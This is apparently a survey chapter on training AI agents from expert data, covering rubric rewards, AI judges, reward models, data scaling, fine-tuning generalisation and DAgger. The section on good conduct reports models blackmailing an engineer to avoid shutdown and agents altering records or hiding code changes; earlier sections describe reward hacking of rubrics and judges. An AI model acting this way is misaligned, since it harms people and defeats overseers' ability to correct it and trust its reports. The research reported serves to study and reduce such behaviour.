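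Even before training, the reward gave the model an incentive to name medical items without discussing them. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding one such item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Results improved when the criteria were grouped, so that an answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion and avoided a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. The rubric score rose to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, but the physicians' score was still well below the untrained model's.

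Such results could come from an unreliable judge or a bad rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by comparing the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they examined the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of these that all three panel models rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

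Training with a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's problems. Panel models that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of medical prompts, but without the rubric the same panel models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate and far less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, which is easy to specify, and only 8.6 percent rewarded correctness or the absence of faults, which nobody can list in full.

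These were single replies. An agent has less room to bluff when its result can be easily checked, such as whether a booking exists, and this may partly explain why *DRACO* did so well. For tasks that end in a written report, the medical results are probably the better guide.

### General principles and the judges that apply them

Developers can write general principles and have an AI judge apply them, instead of writing criteria for each task. Constitutional AI, which Mahmoud and colleagues treat as a forerunner of rubric rewards, uses one fixed set of principles for every task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* links the two approaches by treating general principles as a starting point from which a model derives criteria for a particular task. A principle such as "Follow the user's latest instructions" can cover flights, visa forms and other tasks that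 its author did not anticipate, but how well it works depends on how well the judge understands each case.

Wang and colleagues built a test of this understanding. It contains 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories, many of them deliberately hard to tell apart, and a judge has to pick the better one in each pair using criteria for that type of task. Qwen-Plus had the best average, 70.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5 did best on safety refusals, at 84.8 percent, but scored only 45.8 percent on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks. On inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than guessing. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

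The kinds of error matter more than the averages, because training pushes an agent toward whatever its judge wrongly rewards. When a user changed a request halfway through, weak judges often favoured the trajectory that completed the original plan. If our traveller changes the return date from 5 May to 6 May, such a judge may prefer a booking for the 5th. Judges also rewarded needless tool calls over direct answers and gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything, so an agent trained on these verdicts could learn to make useless calls.

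### Reward models trained on comparisons

A reward model trained on travel agents' choices between itineraries can score any new itinerary with little compute, and nobody has to write down what makes an itinerary good. But when an itinerary is unlike those the agents compared, its score is an extrapolation, and there is no written criterion to check it against.

Wang and colleagues also tested six openly available reward models that give each trajectory a single score. The largest averaged 69.2 percent, nearly level with the best AI judge. On error recovery, where the trajectory contains explicit error messages, one of the smaller models reached 75 percent. On safety refusals, all six scored between 49 and 59 percent, and with only 51 such pairs, none is clearly better than chance.

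*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) identifies the likely cause as biases that a reward model can pick up from its training data, which limit it on new goals and environments. It proposes having a language model break each observation into objects and their attributes, then deriving the reward from that description. Across five domains, the resulting rewards were 60 percent closer to the true ones than a trained critic's, and 8 percent closer than an AI judge's. These figures imply that the trained critic's error was more than twice the judge's.

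Learned judges seem to transfer more easily to a new agent than to a new kind of task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small model to use an agent's actions and observations to predict whether an attempt would succeed. The model learned from records of success and failure, not from human comparisons, and it needs a few labelled attempts at each new task. Its score is how often it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, where chance is 0.5. On attempts by an agent absent from the training data, it scored about 0.80 after training on one other agent and 0.84 after training on two. On benchmarks absent from the training data, it did no better than an untrained version, however much data it was trained on. A developer who trains a judge on flight bookings can therefore probably use it on a newer agent, but shouldn't rely on it to judge a different task, such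 as filling in visa forms.

### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn a judge from the demonstrations themselves, by working out what reward would explain the expert's behaviour. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) applies this to language models and shows how it differs from copying. Let $d^{\beta}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the expert produces trajectory $y$ on task $x$, and $d^{\pi}(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model does. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(d^{\beta}\,\|\,d^{\pi})$, which averages over the expert's trajectories and so penalises the model for missing anything the expert does. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\beta})$, averages over the model's own trajectories and penalises it for doing what the expert would not.

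The reversed version requires the expert's probability for trajectories that the expert never recorded, which nobody knows. The standard solution is to train a second model, a discriminator $D$, to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's. A perfect discriminator would output

$$D(y\mid x) = \frac{d^{\beta}(y\mid x)}{d^{\beta}(y\mid x)+d^{\pi}(y\mid x)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{d^{\beta}(y\mid x)}{d^{\pi}(y\mid x)}$$

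The right-hand side is the agent's reward. If the expert books in a certain way 30 percent of the time and the agent does so 10 percent of the time, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is $\log 3$, about 1.1. If the agent books June 5 percent of the time and the expert does so 0.1 percent of the time, the reward for June is about −3.9. The agent gets feedback on its own mistakes without anyone labelling them, which copying alone cannot provide. The interactive methods in Swamy's thesis that compare whole attempts with demonstrations work similarly.

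But the discriminator learns what the expert does, which only partly overlaps with what is good. If the expert never used the price filter, a perfect discriminator gives the filter the lowest possible reward, however well it works. A real discriminator may also rely on irrelevant differences, such as the expert's shorter rationales, which the agent can then imitate to earn reward. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a naive reward model built from demonstrations is prone to this kind of reward hacking, and add that training a model against a discriminator is unstable and takes a lot of compute. The method extends the expert's record to the agent's own states but adds no knowledge that the record lacked.

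### Good conduct as a test case

Nobody can demonstrate good conduct in every situation where an agent might do harm, so safety training has to generalise. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models from several developers by giving them a goal in fictional situations where only harmful actions could achieve it. The models often took those actions, and in some scenarios they blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

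*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of that later research, attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in coverage. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of its safety data was ordinary chat without tool use, with human preferences as the training signal. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat. The researchers think that in agentic tasks, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

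The obvious remedy was to add demonstrations, so the researchers generated dilemmas much like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. In other versions, they changed the transcripts' content.

| Added training data | Harmful behaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
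| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

In the second and third rows, the model refuses the same kind of temptation. The main difference is the explanation it gives, which helped far more than the refusals alone. Kutasov and colleagues also tried to select good transcripts with the preference model from their usual training, which is a reward model. This worked even less well than the plain filter that gave the 15 percent result, probably because the preference model was no better than Claude at judging how an agent should behave in such a setting.

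In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on this data matched the best result from the lookalike dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it led to better behaviour on a broader set of safety tests. So chat data can improve conduct in agentic tasks, if it teaches the model how to reason about such conflicts. Training on lookalikes had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

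Other additions to the training helped even though they never showed the model what to do in the test. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises sped up improvement, even though the tools were useless in those exercises.

Anthropic's written principles, which it calls Claude's constitution, have moved in the same direction. In January 2026 the company replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Explanations can guide the model in situations that their writers never considered. Firm rules are more rigid but harder to argue away, which makes them worth using when a single mistake could be disastrous.

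All of these experiments come from one company and mostly concern two of its smaller or mid-sized model lines. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward. The process also still relies on human expertise, through the text of the constitution. A model wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the stories, but the advice worked only after the model had checked it against principles that people had already settled. In later case studies of simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes further failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change and coached a person who was acting on their behalf.

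## How performance on unseen tasks grows with expert data, and what more would cost

If an agent's training data contains no visa forms, a developer can pay people to record themselves filling some in. That helps with visa forms, but nobody can record every kind of task, so it matters how much extra demonstrations improve performance on tasks that are still missing. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) measures this most clearly, though with a model that is now several generations old.

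### Fifteen thousand tasks on a phone

The AndroidControl dataset contains 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps, which 20 annotators working for Google recorded over a year. For each one, an annotator received a generic description of a feature, such as creating a note, turned it into a specific task in an app of their choice, and carried it out on a real phone. Before each action, the annotator typed a short instruction for it, as if directing someone else. A demonstration therefore has one high-level instruction, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings, and a low-level instruction for every step, such as setting the hours to 6. An agent given low-level instructions mostly has to find the right control on the screen, but it also has to plan the steps if it gets only the high-level instruction.

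Li and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2S, one of Google's smaller models at the time, and measured its step accuracy, the share of steps at which it chose an acceptable action. They ran one in-domain test, on demonstrations from the same mix as the training data, and three out-of-domain tests, on apps, tasks or app categories absent from the training data. The out-of-domain figures below are averages of those three tests.

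| Demonstrations | High-level, in domain | High-level, out of domain | Low-level, in domain | Low-level, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.0% | 72.3% | 70.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.8% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 77.5% |

With 100 demonstrations or fewer, the model did about as well on unfamiliar material (out of domain) as on familiar material (in domain), so the out-of-domain tests were not inherently harder. But going from 1,000 to 10,000 demonstrations raised high-level accuracy by 12 points in domain and only 7 out of domain. Much of what the model learned from the extra demonstrations was how to use the apps they showed.

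### Sixty million demonstrations

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} n$$

Every tenfold increase in data then adds the same $b$ points. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to estimate how many demonstrations a reliable agent would need.

| Target | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
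| 95% of steps, low-level instructions | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of steps, high-level instructions | 1 million | 60 million |
| 99% of steps, high-level instructions | 2 million | 150 million |

The table includes the last row because errors compound across steps. If steps are independent, an agent with 95 percent step accuracy completes 77 percent of five-step tasks, and it needs 99 percent step accuracy to complete 95 percent of them.

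These estimates are uncertain, partly because sixty million demonstrations is more than 4,000 times the largest training set in the experiment. The projection implies a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in data, but the last tenfold increase in the table added only 6.8 points. At that slower rate, the estimate would rise to about 3 billion. The fitted line also mixes two training setups, because the researchers gave the model more adjustable parameters once it had 1,000 demonstrations. However, a working agent might do better than its step accuracy suggests. The test compares each action with a recorded one, so the agent gets little credit for taking a different route and no chance to correct a mistake.

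An even bigger problem is that the line describes one model. On a sample of the in-domain test, GPT-4 Turbo reached 42.1 percent on high-level instructions with a good prompt and no fine-tuning, while PaLM 2S needed more than 100 demonstrations to match it. Better pre-training had made those demonstrations unnecessary. In 2024 Li and colleagues cited a success rate of only 12 percent for agents on desktop applications, measured on the OSWorld benchmark. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 61.4 percent on a corrected version of that benchmark. The leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many demonstrations that took. The finding that accuracy grows more slowly out of domain may well hold for newer models, but the 60 million figure is of historical interest only.

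### The same demonstrations, opposite results

The effect of demonstrations also depends on what the model could already do. *OpenCUA* introduced AgentNet, a set of 22,625 human demonstrations on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Annotators recorded themselves on their own computers and were allowed to make mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the reasoning behind each step and marked the steps that were wrong or redundant. Training skips the marked steps but keeps the later reasoning that identifies and corrects them.

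Wang and colleagues found that a general vision-language model performed much better when they trained it on reasoning as well as recorded actions. Trained on the actions alone, it completed 4.4 percent of OSWorld's tasks. With the reasoning added, it completed 9.8 percent after training on 7,000 Ubuntu demonstrations, and 18.5 percent after training on 27,000 from Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. Most of the additional demonstrations came from Windows and macOS, while the test ran on Ubuntu, so the training transferred between operating systems.

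Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, found the opposite effect when they trained on AgentNet. Their starting model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, could already operate a computer, and its OSWorld score fell from 26.3 percent to between 8 and 10. Training it instead on 93,000 demonstrations by another model, Kimi-K2.5, raised the score to 45.0 percent. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to AgentNet's narrow range of tasks, its lack of complex work across applications and its annotation errors. The starting model probably matters too, because training on human demonstrations could overwrite skills that UI-TARS already had, whereas a general model that completes almost no desktop tasks has few such skills to lose.

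The synthetic data also had advantages unrelated to who produced it. It contained four times as many demonstrations, some of its desktops came from OSWorld's own setup files, and nearly half of its labelled tasks used LibreOffice, which features heavily in the test. But size alone does not explain the result, because the model trained on synthetic data had already reached 27.3 percent after about 700 steps, roughly the length of the AgentNet run.

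Jung and colleagues then kept that number of steps and changed how they picked the demonstrations. Sampling evenly across combinations of applications gave 30.9 percent, while sampling evenly across sets of action types gave 24.9 percent. This suggests that variety of tasks matters more than variety of clicks and keystrokes, but the better method's gain over unselected data is about 13 of OSWorld's 369 tasks.

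### A human route with a model's alternatives

Human and model data can also be combined. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with 312 human demonstrations on Windows, which two people recorded in a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the missing reasoning behind the human actions. The researchers then showed Claude the situation at each step of the demonstrations and sampled nine alternative actions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on both the human actions and the alternatives to produce PC Agent-E.

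| Training data | Share of 141 Windows tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human demonstrations, with reasoning | 17.2% |
| 3,120 of Claude's own attempts | 26.2% |
| Human demonstrations and 2,808 of Claude's own attempts | 26.9% |
| Human demonstrations with nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |

The human demonstrations alone added about three tasks. The augmented set had ten times as many examples, so some of its advantage could come from size, but training on a similar number of Claude's own attempts gave a score 10 points lower. He et al. think this is because errors accumulate when Claude works alone, whereas every state in a human demonstration is on the way to a finished task. People supplied these good states, and Claude added more actions for each one. Nobody carried out the alternative actions or checked that they worked, so the data doesn't include what happens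 after them.

The gaps in the data also showed up when PC Agent-E was allowed 50 steps instead of 30. Its score fell from 36.0 to 31.4 percent, mainly because it failed to notice when it had finished, carried on and sometimes undid its own work. More than 90 percent of the human demonstrations had 15 steps or fewer, so the agent had seen few long tasks. A smaller model gained much less from the same data, rising from 5.0 to 6.4 percent, which He and colleagues attribute to its weaker knowledge of software and less accurate clicking.

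### More trajectories or better ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting more trajectories and selecting better ones. Han (2026) compared the two in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on recorded agent trajectories from software repair. Trajectories received a higher quality score if they were short and varied, used what the agent had read, and did not repeat failed actions. Han measured success by the model's loss on unseen trajectories, because a model of this size solves only about 1 percent of the real software issues in the usual test.

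Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the loss by about 13 percent. Choosing the highest-scoring trajectories instead of a random sample cut it by less than 1 percent at either size, which was not statistically significant. At 2,000 trajectories, the reduction from choosing grew to 3.6 percent and was statistically significant ($p = 0.016$). Han interprets this as a sign that quality starts to matter more as data grows. However, the test set for this result was chosen with the same quality score, and results on the two other test sets differed.

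| Test trajectories | Loss after training on 2,000 random trajectories | Loss after training on the 2,000 highest-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.387 | 0.373 |
| Random | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Lowest-scoring | 0.419 | 0.427 |

Filtering made the model better at predicting the kind of trajectory the filter keeps, slightly worse at predicting the kind it rejects, and no better on average. The evidence is also limited, because each test set has 200 trajectories, each configuration was trained only once, and the significant result is one of about a dozen comparisons. None of the trained models produced a correctly formatted tool call, so a lower loss did not produce a working agent. The most influential part of the filter's score penalised agents for repeating an action after an error. This penalty removes poor examples, but it may also remove some of the few trajectories in which an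 agent eventually recovers from an error.

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for small datasets. It reports fine-tuning GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 demonstrations of programming and research work. The model's score on AgencyBench, a test of ten long tasks in the same two fields, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 percent. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from an existing collection raised the score only to 47.8 percent.

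*LIMI* used only 78 demonstrations, but they average 42,000 tokens each, for a total of more than 3 million. GPT-5 carried out the tasks with guidance from four doctoral students, and they repeated each task until it succeeded. The demonstrations also resemble the test tasks. One example query from Xiao and colleagues asks for a program that plays the board game Gomoku, as does one of the ten AgencyBench tasks. On seven measures from other benchmarks, the average rose only from 42.1 to 45.6 percent. A small set of demonstrations can evidently draw out abilities that a large model already has, but *LIMI* offers much weaker evidence that it prepares the model for unfamiliar work.

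### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

Some researchers attribute the weak transfer to supervised fine-tuning itself. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this by changing a rule between training and testing. In one task, the model followed written directions through a city, choosing among compass directions such as north and east during training and between left and right in the test. The starting model picked the correct action at 80.8 percent of steps under the new rule. Reinforcement learning on the old rule raised this to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning on the old rule lowered it to 1.3 percent. In a card game with a changed rule, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 11.5 to 15.0 percent, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4 percent.

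Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that a model can fail this way while still being able to do the task, because it has learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After training on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the Sokoban puzzles when the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for "up". When the researchers kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old names, the model solved 93 percent.

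The remedy was to give the moves different random names in each training example. Written reasoning helped with the separate problem of solving puzzles harder than those in the training data.

| Training | Success with new names (range over three tests) | Success with a larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 84–92% | 9% |
| Reasoning and answers | 22–80% | 28% |
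| Reasoning and answers, varied names | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55–76% | 10% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning with the right data. Their results show that the collapse is avoidable, but the comparison favours fine-tuning. The reasoning used for fine-tuning came from a model that had already learned these games by reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model benefited from that practice. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak. With a Llama model, it solved only 43 percent of the ordinary puzzles. Varied names helped because the researchers knew that names would change. As with hand-written rules, a developer has to foresee what will vary in use.

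Stopping too early can also make transfer look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. Performance in other fields first dipped, then recovered and passed its starting point. After eight passes through the data, accuracy on a coding test had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent, despite no coding problems in the training data. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples also beat a single pass through 20,000. In the synthetic run of Jung and colleagues, the score had also fallen to 11.7 percent early on before it rose above the original model's.

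Ren and colleagues found that transfer depended on having good solutions to train on and a capable model. Weaker models copied the length of the reasoning but did not benefit from it. Training on the long solutions also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. These tests show that supervised fine-tuning can transfer a way of reasoning, but none involved acting in an environment, so they don't show whether an agent would cope with an unfamiliar website.

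Others change the loss instead of the data. The gradient of the usual loss for a token with probability $p$ is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

so a token that the model considered very unlikely, with $p = 0.01$, gets a weight of 100, while one with $p = 0.5$ gets a weight of 2. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply the loss by $p$, which cancels this factor, and report better generalisation in mathematics and coding. For expert demonstrations there is a likely drawback. The actions an agent finds improbable include its expert's most instructive ones, and this change makes it learn them more slowly.

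Agents trained with reinforcement learning also struggle in unfamiliar environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents generalised well to new tasks within one environment, but their transfer to other environments depended on how much the background knowledge, observations and available actions differed from those in training. Training on several environments at once helped, much as a wider mix of applications helped agents trained on demonstrations.

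### What a demonstration costs

Estimates of the time per demonstration vary widely. AndroidControl's 20 annotators averaged about three demonstrations each per working day, if they worked full-time. That average includes several weeks of training and the time spent inventing tasks and describing every step. The people who recorded PC Agent-E's data needed about three minutes per demonstration.

Completing five-step tasks reliably in unfamiliar apps is projected to require 150 million demonstrations. Recording them would take 7.5 million hours at three minutes each, or nearly 200,000 working years at the slower AndroidControl pace. *AgentSynth* assumed wages of 2 to 25 dollars an hour. At those rates, the total would cost between 15 million dollars, with the faster pace and lowest wage, and about 10 billion dollars, with the slower pace and highest wage. A large laboratory could afford the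 lower figure, but it would still have to find 150 million tasks worth recording.

Good human demonstrations are scarcer in specialised fields, a shortage that *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes as a bottleneck. It provides expert recordings of about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications. The recordings total 55 hours, an average of about 20 seconds per task. Clips this short can teach an agent where a command is, but they contain little of the planning that makes specialist work difficult.

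Long tasks cost far more to demonstrate, because the expert has to do all of the work. If a specialist charges 100 dollars an hour and a task takes 20 hours, one demonstration costs 2,000 dollars. Ten thousand demonstrations would cost 20 million dollars and take 100 person-years.

Laboratories publish little about their training data, so the market for it is only partly visible. Moonshot AI, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, annotated the Ubuntu demonstrations for AgentNet and allowed the release of 5,000 of them. Some *OpenCUA* models were trained on 41,428 demonstrations, nearly half of which remain private.

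In some published projects, experts also do work other than demonstrating. For *LIMI*, doctoral students checked the tasks and guided the model that carried them out. In the research on rubrics, physicians wrote the criteria for judging medical answers. Jung and colleagues, who are mostly at NVIDIA, needed no new human demonstrations, but they filled their simulated desktops with real spreadsheets and presentations and used AgentNet's instructions as examples of how people phrase a task. NVIDIA then used part of their data to train one of its own models. In each case, people supply the tasks, materials or standards, and a model does the repetitive work.

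### When the agent is as good as the expert

More demonstrations also stop helping once the agent has learned all it can from the expert. Supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the agent chooses each action as often as the expert does, including mistakes.

An agent can beat the experts it copies if their mistakes differ. Suppose many experts each take the right action 80 percent of the time and go wrong in different ways. Each expert completes a five-step task about 33 percent of the time. An agent that learns how common each action is, and always takes the most common one, completes it every time. Choosing the most common action does not help if the experts make the same mistake or lack the same knowledge.

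PC Agent-E was trained on human demonstrations and alternative actions suggested by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed 36.0 percent of the Windows tasks, slightly more than Claude's 32.6 percent. But it was still weak where Claude was weak, solving two of the 42 LibreOffice tasks in the test, compared with Claude's one. Preference pairs that always favour the expert's action can limit an agent more strictly to what the expert can do.

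A model that already does a task as well as skilled people has little to gain from copying them. An average specialist's demonstrations could even make it worse, although an exceptional specialist's might still improve it. If a program can check the results, as it often can in coding, developers can also improve the agent without demonstrations.

Experts may remain useful for longer in work that is harder to check, such as research. A model might settle for its first idea where a good researcher would keep looking, and no simple test would detect the difference.

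An expert could demonstrate such work, but the recording would mostly show the result of each decision, such as which findings go into the summary. The expert would have to explain the reasons, or a model would have to guess them, as Claude did for the Windows recordings. Using a model to grade the work is also risky, because language models used as judges tend to favour their own output.

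## Asking the expert about states the agent reaches itself

Extra demonstrations mostly show an agent more of the states that experts reach. A developer can instead let the agent work on a task, then ask the expert what to do in the situations that arise. This method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and Ross and colleagues designed it to get their linear error bound. The expert still supplies all the answers, many of them for states the agent reached itself.

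### How DAgger works

With language models, the expert is usually a stronger model, the teacher, and the agent in training is the student. Training runs in rounds. In round $i$ the two share the work according to a mixed policy:

$$\mu_i = \beta_i\,\pi_e + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_{\theta_i}$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the teacher's policy, $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is the student's current policy, and $\beta_i$ is the probability that the teacher takes any given turn. Each round has five steps:

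1. Run the mixed policy on a batch of tasks, choosing at random at each turn whether the teacher or the student acts.
2. Record every state that comes up.
3. Ask the teacher for its action in each of those states, including the ones where the student acted.
4. Add these pairs of state and teacher's action to the data from earlier rounds.
5. Retrain the student on all the data with supervised fine-tuning, and lower $\beta$ for the next round.

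Take a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Users could name the files it should ignore in a single string, but not in a list. The fault is in a file called config.py. A few turns of a DAgger run might look like this:

| Turn | Who acts | Action carried out | Label from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher | Search the code for "ignore" | Search the code for "ignore" |
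| 2 | Student | Open linter.py | Open config.py |
| 3 | Student | Open linter.py again | Open config.py |
| 4 | Teacher | Open config.py | Open config.py |

The label at turn 3 is the most useful, because the teacher's demonstrations would rarely contain that state. The student also never learns to copy its own detour, because every label comes from the teacher.

Each round makes the dataset bigger, and the extra data alone could explain an improvement. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this possibility on a robot task by comparing students trained on the same number of labels, 26,373. A student trained only on the teacher's states succeeded in 66.7 percent of test scenes, while one trained with labels on its own states succeeded in 87.8 percent. Using more than four times as many labels on the teacher's states raised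 the success rate from 66.7 to only 78.8 percent.

### A test on software repair

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that fix bugs. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. The researchers trained the students on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each repair. They then measured how many issues the students resolved in SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500, of which 466 ran on their system.

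| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The strongest baseline was on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's actions instead of supplying its own. DAgger beat it by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger, or about 18 and 17 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither gain is convincing alone, but seeing the same ordering with both students strengthens the evidence somewhat. A reinforcement learning baseline barely improved on the untrained models, but it used far fewer tasks.

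DAgger's lead over SFT is harder to interpret, because SFT used 684 successful trajectories while DAgger collected up to 2,560 over five rounds. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured covariate shift, which is more informative. They let the 4B students act alone and calculated how far the students' choices diverged from the teacher's in the states the students reached. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

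The teacher acted on each turn with probability 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. At 0.6, the student acts alone for a given five turns in a row only about 1 percent of the time, so the data contains few states that the student reached through a long run of its own actions.

The AggreVaTe-style variant, modeled on an algorithm in Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), includes longer detours. The student acts alone for up to 40 turns, and then the teacher finishes the task. This variant did worse than turn-by-turn mixing, so longer detours don't always make better training data.

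Li, Qiang and colleagues also show how these methods relate to each other. Apart from an optional penalty for changing the model too much, all of them maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

where $p_s$ is the source of the states, $p_a$ is the source of the actions used as labels, and $w$ is the weight on each example.

| Method | Source of states | Source of labels | Weight |
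|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| DAgger-style | Teacher and student, mixed turn by turn | Teacher | 1 |
| AggreVaTe-style | Student first, then teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | How much likelier the teacher was to take the action, on a log scale |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | How much better the action turned out than expected |

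DAgger differs from SFT only in its states, so developers can reuse their fine-tuning software and need nothing from the teacher except text.

### Handing over to the expert once

Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* gives two reasons why DAgger is awkward for language agents. When the student acts, the teacher's suggested action is not carried out, so tests cannot show whether it would have worked. Querying the teacher at every turn also takes a lot of computation, because it forces a language model to redo calculations on earlier text that it would normally store.

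In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) therefore switch models only once per attempt. The student starts the task, and the expert, a stronger model, takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and completes it. They keep the attempt only if the repair passes all the tests, and train the student only on the expert's turns.

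In the yamllint case from their data, the student spent 29 turns searching the code and rereading the same few files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then took over, found two places in config.py that rejected lists, wrote a script to reproduce the error, and fixed both places. The resulting example shows how to make progress after 29 wasted turns, which an ordinary demonstration from Claude would not.

To measure how far students drift, Lauffer and colleagues ran students and expert on ten tasks and converted the history after each turn into 4,096 numbers with a text-embedding model. They compared the two sets of histories using the Fréchet distance:

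$$d^2 = \lVert m_S - m_E\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_E$ are the average histories of student and expert, and $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$ describe how each set spreads around its average. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Samples of the expert's own histories stayed close to each other throughout. These students had already trained on the expert's demonstrations, so copying had not prevented the drift. The measure is crude, though, because each estimate of spread uses only ten histories, and a harmless difference in approach raises the distance just as a mistake does.

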